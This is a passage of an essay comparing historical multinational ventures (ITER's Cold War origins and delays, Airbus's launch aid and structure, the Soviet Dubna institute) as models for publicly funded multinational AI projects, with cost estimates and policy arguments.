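The gigafactories fail almost all of these tests, and grants from RAISE are no substitute for a laboratory. Hoos and Irgens have a stake in this, since their members would be among the main users of the academic facility they want. They also overstate slightly when they say CERN takes only public money, because its Convention allows it to accept gifts without improper conditions. But they are right on their main point, that the EU has mostly paid for many separate projects, whereas CERN's founders agreed to pay for one.

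EFAI comes closer, because it is a single research organisation. It still depends on private partners for much of its money, and their commitments last five years, while CERN's members pay for as long as they belong. Its size is a bigger problem if the aim is to compete, since one billion euros is about a thirtieth of what CFG thought necessary. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, gives its computing allowance as 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is correct, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, while the Commission has described one gigafactory as having around 100,000. Le Fil IA also says that the laboratory will study new designs for AI, including models of the physical world. With that much compute, exploring ideas that the big companies have neglected is a more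 realistic goal than matching their models, and it is closer to what CERN does.

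## How did Cold War rivals come to build ITER together, and what has it produced?

ITER began with a Soviet proposal in 1985, and it is the only one of the four joint ventures to include major military rivals. It is also by far the slowest, since the reactor is not expected to start work until 2034.

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold a very hot gas of charged particles, called a plasma. In the plasma, deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse into helium and release energy. ITER's main aim is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds while using 50 megawatts to heat the plasma, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. ITER will not generate electricity.

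### From Paris to Geneva

Evgeny Velikhov, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, had known Mikhail Gorbachev since they were students. When Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, Velikhov saw a chance to propose a joint project with the West. In an interview thirty years later, *Evgeny Velikhov* (Petrov, 2015), he recalled describing the idea to Michael Roberts, an American fusion official, in a Vienna restaurant. Roberts was sure nothing would come of it. But Gorbachev liked the idea and raised it with President Mitterrand in Paris in autumn 1985. Mitterrand supported it at once and recommended it to the Americans.

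On 25 October 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that their countries sponsor a prototype fusion reactor together with other nations. Gorbachev was due to meet President Reagan in Geneva less than four weeks later. *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (Casey and Nall, 1985), a declassified exchange of CIA notes, records the offer.

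The two countries' scientists had already been working with European and Japanese teams since 1978 to design a test reactor called INTOR under the IAEA. Velikhov said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had soured relations and that Western governments then discussed fusion without Moscow. But the design work continued. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars* (1985), the leader of the American team said that Soviet scientists had contributed important ideas that the Americans would not otherwise have had.

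In Washington, the Energy and State Departments supported the proposal and the Pentagon opposed it. According to Velikhov, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his colleague Richard Perle were "totally against" it. In ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*, Charles Newstead, a State Department physicist, recalls "shouting matches" in the White House Situation Room. His opponents feared "giving the Russians the secret of 'Star Wars'", Reagan's planned defence against ballistic missiles. They had some grounds for this fear, because Star Wars included research on particle beams as weapons, and fusion scientists use particle beams to heat plasma.

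The project's supporters won. The official record at the Reagan Library (1985) lists Shultz and Jack Matlock, a White House adviser who favoured the project, among the Americans at the summit, but not Weinberger. In ITER's *Michael Roberts*, Roberts recalls later hearing that Reagan wanted the project because American and Soviet engineers would live and work together.

Fusion came last of the thirteen points in the joint statement of 21 November. Reagan and Gorbachev advocated "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion energy, "for the benefit of all mankind", but did not commit to a reactor, a site or a budget. The White House's *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), a fact sheet issued the same day, addressed the Pentagon's objection by pointing out that scientists in many countries already understood the basics of fusion devices and that the Soviet Union had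 built advanced ones. The United States would also follow the rules of COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales of sensitive technology to communist countries.

### Why governments could share fusion

In the early 1950s American, British and Soviet scientists worked on fusion in secret, partly because a fusion reactor might have made plutonium for bombs. According to ITER's *History of Fusion*, this looked about ten times cheaper than using fission. Making plutonium takes spare neutrons, and the cost of a plant usually rises with its power. A fission reaction provides about one spare neutron and 200 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. A fusion reaction provides one fast neutron, which can knock more neutrons out of other atoms, and only 17.5 MeV.

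But nobody could keep a plasma hot and confined for long enough, so a fusion plant that made plutonium was a long way off. In 1958 the three countries released most of their research at a UN conference in Geneva, and cooperation soon became routine. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a tokamak in Moscow had reached much higher temperatures than other types of machine. A British team took its own laser equipment there the next year and confirmed the result, and laboratories elsewhere began building tokamaks. Velikhov told ITER that by 1985 fusion was a field in which the Soviet Union could work "on equal terms with any country in the world".

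This openness applied to magnetic confinement, the method ITER uses. The Geneva proposal did not cover the other main method, inertial confinement, which uses lasers or other beams to crush a small pellet of fuel. This creates conditions closer to those in a hydrogen bomb. Weapons laboratories use such experiments to study how bombs work, and the United States kept much of the research secret until the 1990s.

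The White House expected fusion to supply energy only in the middle or later part of the twenty-first century, so neither government was giving up anything it could soon sell or use against the other.

### From a design to a treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev confirmed the plan at Reykjavik in October 1986 and brought in Japan and Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body. The four partners drew up a first design under the IAEA between 1988 and 1990. More detailed engineering work began in 1992. Each partner hosted part of the project, with teams in San Diego, Garching near Munich, and Naka in Japan, and the supervising council's official seat in Moscow.

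By 1992 Russia had replaced the Soviet Union, which makes ITER's origin less impressive as an example of cooperation between enemies. During the Cold War the two sides shared only design studies, which were cheap and committed nobody to building anything, and all the expensive decisions came after it ended.

The project nearly ended in 1998, when the United States withdrew because the reactor was going to cost €10 billion. The remaining partners settled for a smaller reactor, and their revised design of 2001 halved the estimate to €5 billion. The United States returned in 2003, and China and South Korea joined that year.

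The members then quarrelled over the site for eighteen months. Europe offered Cadarache, in southern France, and Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while China and Russia supported Europe. Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for extra staff posts, some of Europe's manufacturing orders and European money for fusion facilities in Japan. Europe also agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general.

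India joined soon afterwards, and the seven members signed the ITER Agreement on 21 November 2006, exactly twenty-one years after the Geneva statement. As host, Europe pays about 45% of the construction cost, and each of the others pays about 9%. All the members share the knowledge the project produces and may use it only for peaceful purposes. They can also run their own tokamaks.

The agreement makes it much harder to leave ITER than Intelsat, whose members needed to give only three months' notice. An ITER member had to wait ten years after the agreement took effect before it could leave, and would still owe its share of the construction cost. Europe, as host, cannot leave at all. Even with these terms, the money did not always arrive on time. For 2008, the US Congress provided almost none of the $160 million the Bush administration had requested for ITER.

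### Building one reactor in seven places

Members supply most of their share in kind. The negotiators gave each component a fixed value in a notional currency, and a member that delivers the component gets credit for that value, whatever it spent. If a part costs more than expected, the member that promised it pays the difference. Each member has its own agency, which orders the parts from domestic companies.

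This system makes ITER easier to defend at home, because governments spend much of the money on their own industry. The European Commission says more than €6 billion has been invested in European companies. Russia set up a plant at Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year. Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), a report from Russian state media, calls the creation of a domestic superconductor industry Russia's greatest benefit from ITER.

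Members also wanted to learn how to make the most advanced parts, so the negotiators often gave the same job to several of them. Six members made superconducting cable for the main magnets. Europe and Japan divided the nineteen magnet coils that used the cable, including one spare. Europe made five of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, and South Korea made the other four. ITER therefore had to train two sets of manufacturers to make heavy steel parts that fit together to within millimetres, whereas a single manufacturer could have bought one set of tools and applied what it learned on the first sector to the other eight.

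Delays and faults followed. Europe was to make seven of the vacuum vessel's sectors, but fell behind and passed two to South Korea. Its last sector reached the site only in autumn 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The edges of some Korean sectors were slightly the wrong shape for welding. Engineers also found cracks in the pipes that cool the thermal shields, which protect the magnets from heat. In 2023 workers had to lift out a section of the reactor they had installed the year before.

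Duplication explains only some of this. The cracked pipes were a manufacturing fault that could also have happened with a single supplier, and having two makers of vessel sectors let South Korea take over work when Europe was late. A presentation by the Worldwide Industrial Fusion Network (2025) lists other causes of delay, including the pandemic, problems with the French nuclear regulator and unrealistic plans. In-kind supply probably made all of these harder to manage, because the central organisation had to coordinate companies that worked for seven different agencies. In 2014 an independent report warned that the project was in "a malaise" and called for an overhaul of its management.

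### Dates and costs

ITER's managers once expected the first plasma in 2016. They moved the date to 2019, then to 2020 and, in a schedule adopted in 2016, to 2025. In 2024 they replaced that schedule with one that starts later but with a more complete machine, so the dates in the first row below refer to different events. The 2025 run would have been a short test with little scientific value, whereas the 2034 start should lead to 27 months of research. The dates come from a summary by ITER (2024).

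| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The last row matters most because ITER needs tritium to reach its target of 500 megawatts. On the current schedule, operation with tritium will start 54 years after the Geneva summit.

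Construction has gone better since 2024. On 25 and 26 November 2026, crews lowered the seventh of the reactor's nine main sections into place, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side at the tightest points. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the project is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, with the last two sections due by mid-2027. Workers must then weld the sections into a single chamber.

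Nobody knows exactly what ITER will cost. The estimate rose from €5 billion in 2001 to around €15 billion in 2010, and the 2024 schedule added €5 billion to the central organisation's costs. Voltgrid News's total of €22 billion is almost certainly too low at today's prices, because Europe alone expects to spend €25.8 billion on its promised contribution, according to the European Court of Auditors. If the other members were spending as much relative to their shares, the total would be about €57 billion. Their real costs could be quite different, and most of them do not have to publish what their components cost, as ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* acknowledges.

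Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that the new schedule will cost Europe an extra €4.2 billion and push the project's end date from 2042 to 2059. The auditors warned that Euratom might not be able to sustain the higher contributions.

ITER has not yet produced a plasma. Its results so far are a partly built reactor, factories that can make parts for other reactors, and much engineering knowledge, some of which it now shares with private fusion companies. Sibylle Günter, the scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, told Physics World that she knew of no other project that would study the problems of fusion as thoroughly in the foreseeable future. Some private companies promise fusion power sooner. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, says that commercial fusion will need several technologies that ITER will not provide.

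ITER's members have also begun to compete more openly as fusion has come to look more commercially viable. In September 2026 the European energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, visited the site and said he wanted the EU to be the first to commercialise fusion (ITER, *A key strategic technology for Europe*).

### Russia since 2022

ITER kept Russia as a full member after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, whereas CERN broke with it. A European Commission official told the European Parliament that March that "there is no provision in the ITER agreement that would allow the exclusion" of a signatory, according to Science|Business' *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project ‘not an easy subject’* (2022). He thought a lesser sanction was technically possible, but the members would have had to agree on it, and China and India had not condemned the invasion.

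ITER also needed Russian parts. Russia was a major supplier of superconductor for the magnets and was making eight gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with microwaves. These would provide a third of ITER's microwave heating capacity. In November 2022, in the ninth month of the war in Ukraine, Russia shipped a magnet nine metres wide to France (Euronews, *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France*, 2022).

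Relations between ITER and Russia have since grown closer. All seven members attended the council meeting of June 2026. Earlier that month Barabaschi had signed a research and training agreement in Saint Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, which built the first tokamak, and accepted an honorary doctorate from it. In December 2026 the institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said Russians would take several management posts at Cadarache.

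This has made some Europeans uneasy. In 2025 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how ITER could end its dependence on Russia. Jørgensen replied that a state can leave only by its own choice (Harici, *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*). In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026) calls it an illusion that large scientific projects can stay outside politics. From a Ukrainian point of view that is a serious objection, since ITER gives a Russian state laboratory prestige, contracts and training for its scientists during the war. But fusion experiments do little for the Russian army, and expelling Russia would have delayed the reactor further.

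### What ITER suggests about AI

ITER's survival since 2022 is better evidence that rivals can work together than its Cold War origin. Its members kept building the reactor together while some of them were arming Ukraine against Russia, another member. They could do so partly because each had supplied parts that the others could not quickly replace. An AI project might create a similar dependence if one member provided chips, another the machines that make them and another the electricity. But while Russia cannot move the ITER reactor to its own territory, a member of an AI project could copy the weights of a trained model and would then depend less on the others.

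The arguments in the White House fact sheet of 1985 are a rough guide to which AI work rivals might share. American officials could point out that the Soviet Union already knew the basic science, that it had its own advanced machines and that useful fusion power was decades away. China likewise knows the basic science of AI and has strong models. The third argument doesn't apply to AI, because companies already sell frontier AI and armed forces already use it. Research on making AI reliable is a closer match to fusion, and Ho and colleagues drew on ITER for their proposed safety project. But some of that research could also make models more capable, so governments would have to argue over each topic, much as Newstead and his opponents argued over fusion.

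The United States shared fusion research with the Soviet Union without relaxing its controls on sensitive technology. It could likewise cooperate with China on published safety research while still restricting chip exports. This would require much less of either government than a joint project to build AGI, but it would also give each less control over what the other built.

The time ITER took is harder to accept in a model for AI governance. Its members could spend twenty-one years going from a summit to a treaty because nobody else was about to build a working fusion power station. An AI project that took even a quarter of that time would start more than five years behind the AI companies, unless its members had agreed to hold those companies back.

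Russia's position also shows the danger of a treaty with no way to expel a member. Such a treaty can keep rivals working together through a crisis, and a government might be reluctant to join an AI project that could expel it. But a member that went to war with its partners' allies would keep its access to whatever the project had built.

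## How did Airbus succeed, and could middle powers repeat it for AI?

The founders of Airbus had to move faster than ITER's. In the 1960s Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed dominated the airliner market, and no European company was big enough to catch up alone. France and West Germany joined forces to compete. In 2019 Airbus delivered 863 airliners, more than twice as many as Boeing, partly because regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 Max.

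Some writers want middle powers (states other than the United States and China with substantial wealth or technical capacity) to build their own AI competitor on the model of Airbus. Such a competitor would have no power to restrain American or Chinese developers, just as Airbus never had any say over what Boeing built.

### Why Britain left

In September 1967 the French, British and West German governments agreed to start work on the A300, a twin-engined airliner with about 300 seats. France and Britain would each do 37.5% of the work and West Germany 25%, according to Airbus. Rookes writes in *Perfidious Albion?* that France and Britain struck a bargain in which France would lead the design of the aircraft and Rolls-Royce would supply the engine.

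Rolls-Royce was also developing an engine for Lockheed's TriStar, and its engineers spent more time on that. Roger Béteille, who managed the Airbus project, learned that the two engines for an A300 would cost more than the three for a TriStar, which had more seats. The partners then reduced the A300 to 250 seats, and Rolls-Royce dropped out. The British government was short of money after devaluing the pound in 1967, and it could not cancel its share of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, under its treaty with France. In December 1968 the technology minister, Tony Benn, refused to commit money to the new A300 design, and Britain withdrew early the next year.

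Airbus survived partly because Hawker Siddeley, the British company responsible for the wings, stayed in the project after the British government withdrew. France and West Germany signed a new agreement on 29 May 1969, and the A300 flew with American engines. Concorde's treaty held its partners together much better, but only British and French airlines ever bought the plane for regular service.

### One aircraft, separate factories

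The partners founded Airbus Industrie on 18 December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets independent companies run a joint business without merging. Airbus Industrie coordinated the engineering and handled all marketing, sales and service, according to *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*. The partners kept their own factories and delivered fully equipped sections to Toulouse for final assembly. The French company Aérospatiale and the West German consortium Deutsche Airbus each had 36.5% of the manufacturing, Hawker Siddeley had 20% and Fokker-VFW had 7%, Airways reports.

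Spain's CASA took 4.2% of Airbus in the early 1970s, which left the French and German partners with 47.9% each. In January 1979 British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, bought 20%, and the French and German shares fell to 37.9% each. Unlike the United States in Intelsat, no Airbus partner could outvote all the others.

Airbus also avoided ITER's duplication of work. The British specialised in wings, the Germans in fuselages and the Spanish in tails, and each got better at its job with every aircraft. The weakness was that each partner sold its sections to a company it only partly owned, so a partner could gain by overcharging for them even if that made the whole aircraft harder to sell.

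Governments financed much of the cost of developing new aircraft through launch aid, which were loans on better terms than a bank would offer. The partners repaid the loans through a royalty on each sale, so governments lost money if an aircraft sold badly. The think tank American Compass (2023) puts total launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018.

Under the test in European Sources Online's *Time for Europe to scrap launch aid?*, such a loan contains no subsidy if the expected royalties, discounted to their present value, equal the money lent. Suppose a government lends $1 billion and has an even chance of receiving either $3 billion or nothing ten years later. The expected repayment is $1.5 billion. At a discount rate of 4%, that is worth about $1 billion today, so the loan contains no subsidy. At 10%, it is worth only about $580 million, and the remaining $420 million or so is a subsidy.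 Nobody can be sure of the right rate or the odds for an aircraft unlike any before it.

### Twenty years to a profit

The A300 entered service in May 1974, during an oil crisis. By that November, airlines had placed only 19 firm orders. Airbus then lent several aircraft to the American carrier Eastern Airlines, which ordered 23 in April 1978. This order was Airbus's breakthrough in the American market, although the company had to play down the fact that the aircraft was European.

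Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990. By the early 1990s it had 30–35% of the market for large airliners, and Boeing had more than half. Works in Progress attributes Airbus's success mainly to its focus on customers, and the loan to Eastern is a good example of that focus. Airbus was also lucky in its rivals. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had launched similar aircraft at almost the same time and competed with each other for the same buyers. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

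The French, German and Spanish partners merged in July 2000 into a single company, EADS, which later took the name Airbus. By the time of the merger, the founders' equal shares and separate accounts had become a handicap, but they had kept the governments paying for three decades.

The American government objected to launch aid throughout. In 1992 it agreed with the European Community to limit direct support to a third of an aircraft's development cost. The US abandoned that agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU complained in turn about American help for Boeing. The WTO found unlawful subsidies on both sides. It allowed American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. The two sides suspended these tariffs in 2021 for five years.

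### A Public AI Company

Seabright noted in *National and European Champions* that Airbus's success had led many observers, especially in France, to recommend the same policy for other industries. The most direct version for AI is *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a Public AI Company for countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain.

Each country would nominate an organisation that already does some AI work, such as the French company Mistral or Japan's public laboratory RIKEN. The joint company would handle pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. It would also share compute and sell the result under one brand. The national organisations would adapt the models to their own languages, run them in local data centres and deal with the public. Tan and colleagues compare them to national airlines, which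 fly aircraft built by other companies.

Tan and colleagues prefer Airbus to CERN for commercial reasons. They accept that a research consortium can create public value and protect sovereignty, but think it has the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. They say public laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers but still produce models that hardly anyone uses, which they blame on bureaucracy, fear of legal trouble and a lack of people who can develop and sell products. A consortium of twenty laboratories would pursue twenty research agendas, whereas a company would have to decide what customers wanted.

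Airbus is a weaker model for dividing the work. The economist François Chesnais found that partnerships like Airbus suited products that companies could easily split into parts. A British factory can finish a wing and send it to Toulouse. Pre-training is much harder to divide, because all the data and chips contribute to the same set of weights. Tan and colleagues partly solve this by pooling pre-training and leaving later stages to the members, but most countries would then have little part in the most important work.

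They also reject permanent national quotas, because they fear politics would decide who did what. Rejecting quotas makes sense technically, but guaranteed work was one of the main reasons governments paid for Airbus, and a country whose laboratory lost its share of the work might stop contributing.

### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, proposes a broader plan. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio helped write it, as did Holger Hoos, who helps lead the European campaign for a CERN for AI. The plan borrows from several precedents and leaves the legal form open. The project would have a few core sites, contributions in money or in kind, and managers who can act quickly under the supervision of member states.

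They argue that countries without frontier AI must either rely on American or Chinese models, which a foreign government can cut off, or avoid those models and fall behind economically and militarily. The danger of a cut-off became obvious in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

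The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site based on the blueprint, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training a model, and each could then run it as much as it needed. The essay gives its authors' views, not the OECD's.

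Abecassis and colleagues think the necessary resources already exist, but their figures show that these resources are uneven. In October 2025 the United States had AI compute equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. The talent figures look much better, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for California years ago, whom the project would have to persuade to return.

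### What would it cost?

Tan and colleagues propose starting with ten people, who they think could build a first product in three months using existing open models and about $150,000 of compute. This might show that laboratories in different countries can work together and find some customers. It would be little evidence that they could build a frontier model, which Tan and colleagues estimate would cost $2 billion.

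Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. They extrapolate from past growth and warn that others expect higher costs. The head of Anthropic, for example, had predicted training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their figure for that year.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a complete project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

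| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Compute rented until those are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and the grid | 13 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Payments to reduce political opposition | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht's figure is so much higher mainly because a laboratory needs far more compute than its final training run uses. It also has to run experiments, train the model further and operate the AI agents that now do much of the research. He assumes 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, roughly what one big American laboratory already plans to add. He calls his numbers informed guesses, and some look low. For example, he allows $3 billion for electricity, but at $70 per megawatt-hour, running data centres that draw five gigawatts would cost that much in a single year. Correcting this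 would hardly change the total.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. Leicht's half-trillion-dollar project would spend less than a fifth of that per year. He argues that it could manage on less because it would not have to serve billions of users while it was catching up.

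However, at $500 billion over four years, the project would spend as much every nine or ten weeks as all of Airbus's launch aid up to 2018. Inflation since the 1970s explains only a small part of the gap. The $500 billion is also many times the planned funding for the EU's gigafactories and the EFAI laboratory.

### Three months at the frontier

Airbus could spend years catching up because aircraft stay on sale for decades. It launched the A320 in 1984, and that family of aircraft was still the main reason it led Boeing 35 years later. Leicht thinks a well-run AI project might deploy a frontier model about two years after the project starts, but that the model would help "for about three months". By then competitors would have released something better, and the project would have to pay for the next model.

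Launch aid would be hard to copy for AI because a model would have to earn back its cost in months, while Airbus's governments could wait decades for royalties on a successful aircraft. Governments could instead take a royalty on everything the company sold, or own its shares, as Leicht suggests. Either way, they would be betting that the company could keep producing frontier models, which is a bigger risk than lending money for one aircraft.

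Abecassis and colleagues hope to avoid the spending race by backing better algorithms, and point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the leaders with much less money. Leicht is sceptical, because he says the low cost figures quoted for Chinese models leave out most of the research behind them, and a company with plenty of compute would probably find any new method first. I think he is right that low-cost methods are a poor basis for a plan to reach and stay at the frontier, because richer competitors can copy them and add more compute.

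The blueprint's timetable has already slipped. It relied on five gigafactories by 2027, but the EU opened bidding only in July 2026, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028.

### Who would buy it?

Airbus sold to a small number of airlines, many of which governments owned or influenced. Tan and colleagues admit that AI is different, since hundreds of millions of people use it and can switch products online. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. Brookings adds that Chinese companies give away models close to the frontier, so another general-purpose model would make less money.

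Governments could still provide customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and building work a year. If they spent 1% of that on jointly developed AI, the company would have €20 billion in annual revenue and could borrow against firm contracts, much as orders from launch customers helped Airbus. WTO rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, but have exceptions for security. The greater danger is that hospitals and ministries would have to use a worse product. Leicht thinks forcing companies to buy the project's models would be a "recipe for disaster" unless the models were good.

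Brookings thinks middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI, from chips to applications, and recommends that they concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, railways, hospitals and defence. Buyers in these sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price, and Japan, South Korea and Germany have the machines and industrial data to train these systems. They would face competition from China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Even this plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but Brookings thinks the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

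A Japanese company, Noetra, is already developing models for robots with investment from 44 companies and organisations, and Brookings suggests building a first joint project around it. Brookings also contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud computing initiative. Airbus had capital, a product and somebody responsible for delivering it, whereas Gaia-X spent years on technical standards and never produced a serious competitor to the American companies.

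### Why Leicht expects it not to happen

Leicht wrote the most detailed plan for reaching the frontier, and he doesn't think governments will carry it out. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said probably no treasury would happily pay its share. The project has no clear business case, and voters might turn against it as AI became less popular. Leicht also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project starting at the end of 2026 would cost about $600 billion.

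The United States could also stop a middle-power AI project. Airbus relied on American engines, which the US government let General Electric sell. An AI project would rely on Nvidia's chips and, at first, on American AI agents to write its code. The US government might withhold both if it thought the project would succeed. Leicht suggests that members respond by threatening to cut off the chipmaking machines and materials that Nvidia depends on. He calls this a highly risky bet because it would use up most of these countries' bargaining power.

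Washington could instead draw members away one by one, for example by offering Britain data centres and guaranteed access to American models. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, which leaves the EU, Canada and Australia. Airbus survived Britain's departure because the company making the wings stayed. An AI project might not survive if a departing government took back its data centres, so Leicht wants members to commit most of their money and equipment irreversibly.

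He also disagrees with Tan and colleagues about using existing laboratories. He would buy the best teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but abandon their brands and structures, because top researchers see them as failures. That would be hard on the companies, but merging laboratories that are all behind would not automatically produce one at the frontier.

Leicht is less convincing when he dismisses a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the best models. He argues that such a project would be useless if the United States withheld its best models and unnecessary if it didn't. But the suspension in June 2026 was temporary. A country that lost access for a few weeks would be much better off with a model six months old than with none, and it might get one by adapting open models. Leicht supports such efforts when they don't need a huge joint project. For now, he would rather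 middle powers negotiated access to American AI and made themselves hard to replace as suppliers.

### Would another developer make AI safer?

Abecassis and colleagues expect members to emphasize trustworthiness more than private companies do. They hope this would attract researchers and push other developers to behave better to keep theirs. They also think owning frontier AI would give middle powers more influence over international rules. Airbus offers some support for this, because the American government agreed to limits on aircraft subsidies in 1992, once Europe had a serious competitor.

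But those limits saved both sides money. A limit on AI capabilities would require a newly successful company to stop improving its product just after the governments that owned it had spent half a trillion dollars on it. Those governments would have a strong reason to resist. The leading companies might also speed up to stay ahead, and there would be one more set of weights to steal. Members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a technology from others. Abecassis and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it would be a serious problem if a model could help people make weapons.

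Countries that mainly want restraint might therefore gain more from threatening to build an Airbus for AI than from building one. MacAskill suggested using the threat to persuade the United States to share control of AGI. But the United States would probably ignore the threat unless those countries had already started funding the project.

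## What did the Soviet bloc build beside Intelsat and CERN?

The Soviet Union was not a founder of CERN or Intelsat, and it responded to each by setting up its own organisation. In 1956 it founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, with ten other communist states. In 1971 it and eight allies signed a treaty for a satellite organisation called Intersputnik. CERN and Intelsat were mainly ventures among friendly countries, though both had some neutral members and CERN also had Yugoslavia, which was communist but independent of the Soviet bloc. Of the four ventures that writers on AI admire, only ITER brought the Soviet Union and the West together.

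### The institute at Dubna

Soviet physicists had some interest in CERN at first. They met its staff at a UN conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955, and both groups were open to working together. French and Yugoslav physicists invited Poland to consider joining. But CERN had stopped admitting new members for at least two years, and an informal Soviet proposal failed.

*Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, by Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, describes Boris Vannikov's November 1955 proposal to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee for a separate institute. Vannikov, a deputy minister in the department responsible for Soviet atomic weapons, argued that the American government had arranged CERN's creation and would use its results. He also doubted that paying for the laboratory would guarantee communist countries access to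 it if there were "possible complications". He said an eastern institute could exchange data and staff with CERN as an equal. Vannikov exaggerated the American role, but Krige's history of CERN suggests he was right that Washington expected to benefit.

The Central Committee also invited India and Yugoslavia, but neither sent delegates. The delegates who attended voted to leave the word "Eastern" out of the institute's name to make it easier for other states to join. Andrei Gromyko, who had argued against the Baruch Plan ten years earlier, co-signed the request to publicise the agreement.

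JINR's members divided the costs much less evenly than CERN's did. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Institute for Nuclear Research*, the Soviet Union paid 47.25%, China 20%, and East Germany and Poland 6.75% each, while Albania, Mongolia and North Korea each paid 0.05%. The agreement barred members from gaining more influence over the institute's science or administration by paying more. Every state had one representative on the finance committee, and a majority of states elected the director, so Albania formally had as much say as the Soviet Union.

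The Soviet government had advantages that did not depend on votes. The institute stood on Soviet territory, and its first two laboratories had been secret Soviet ones, which it took over with their accelerators and staff. If the members dissolved the institute, the Soviet Union would take back all the buildings and equipment and compensate the other members.

The physics done at Dubna was good. The main accelerator there started up in March 1957 and reached 10 billion electronvolts (GeV), a world record that stood until CERN's new machine reached 28 GeV about three years later. Chinese physicists did some of the best early work, including the discovery of a particle called the anti-sigma-minus hyperon, as *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)* recounts. Wang Ganchang, who led the group that found it, then went home and worked on China's atomic bomb.

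China's quarrel with the Soviet Union made this cooperation increasingly difficult. At a meeting in June 1965, the Chinese representative announced that China would leave on 1 July, according to the Wilson Center's *Notice of the Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1965). Although the institute had kept out the rival bloc, it lost its second-largest founding contributor in less than ten years because of a rivalry between its own members.

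The Soviet government also built its next big accelerator outside Dubna, at a national laboratory near Serpukhov that a Soviet state committee controlled. In 1967 it reached 76 GeV, nearly three times the energy of CERN's accelerator. A leading country can therefore support a joint venture generously and still keep its best equipment outside it.

### Exchanges with CERN

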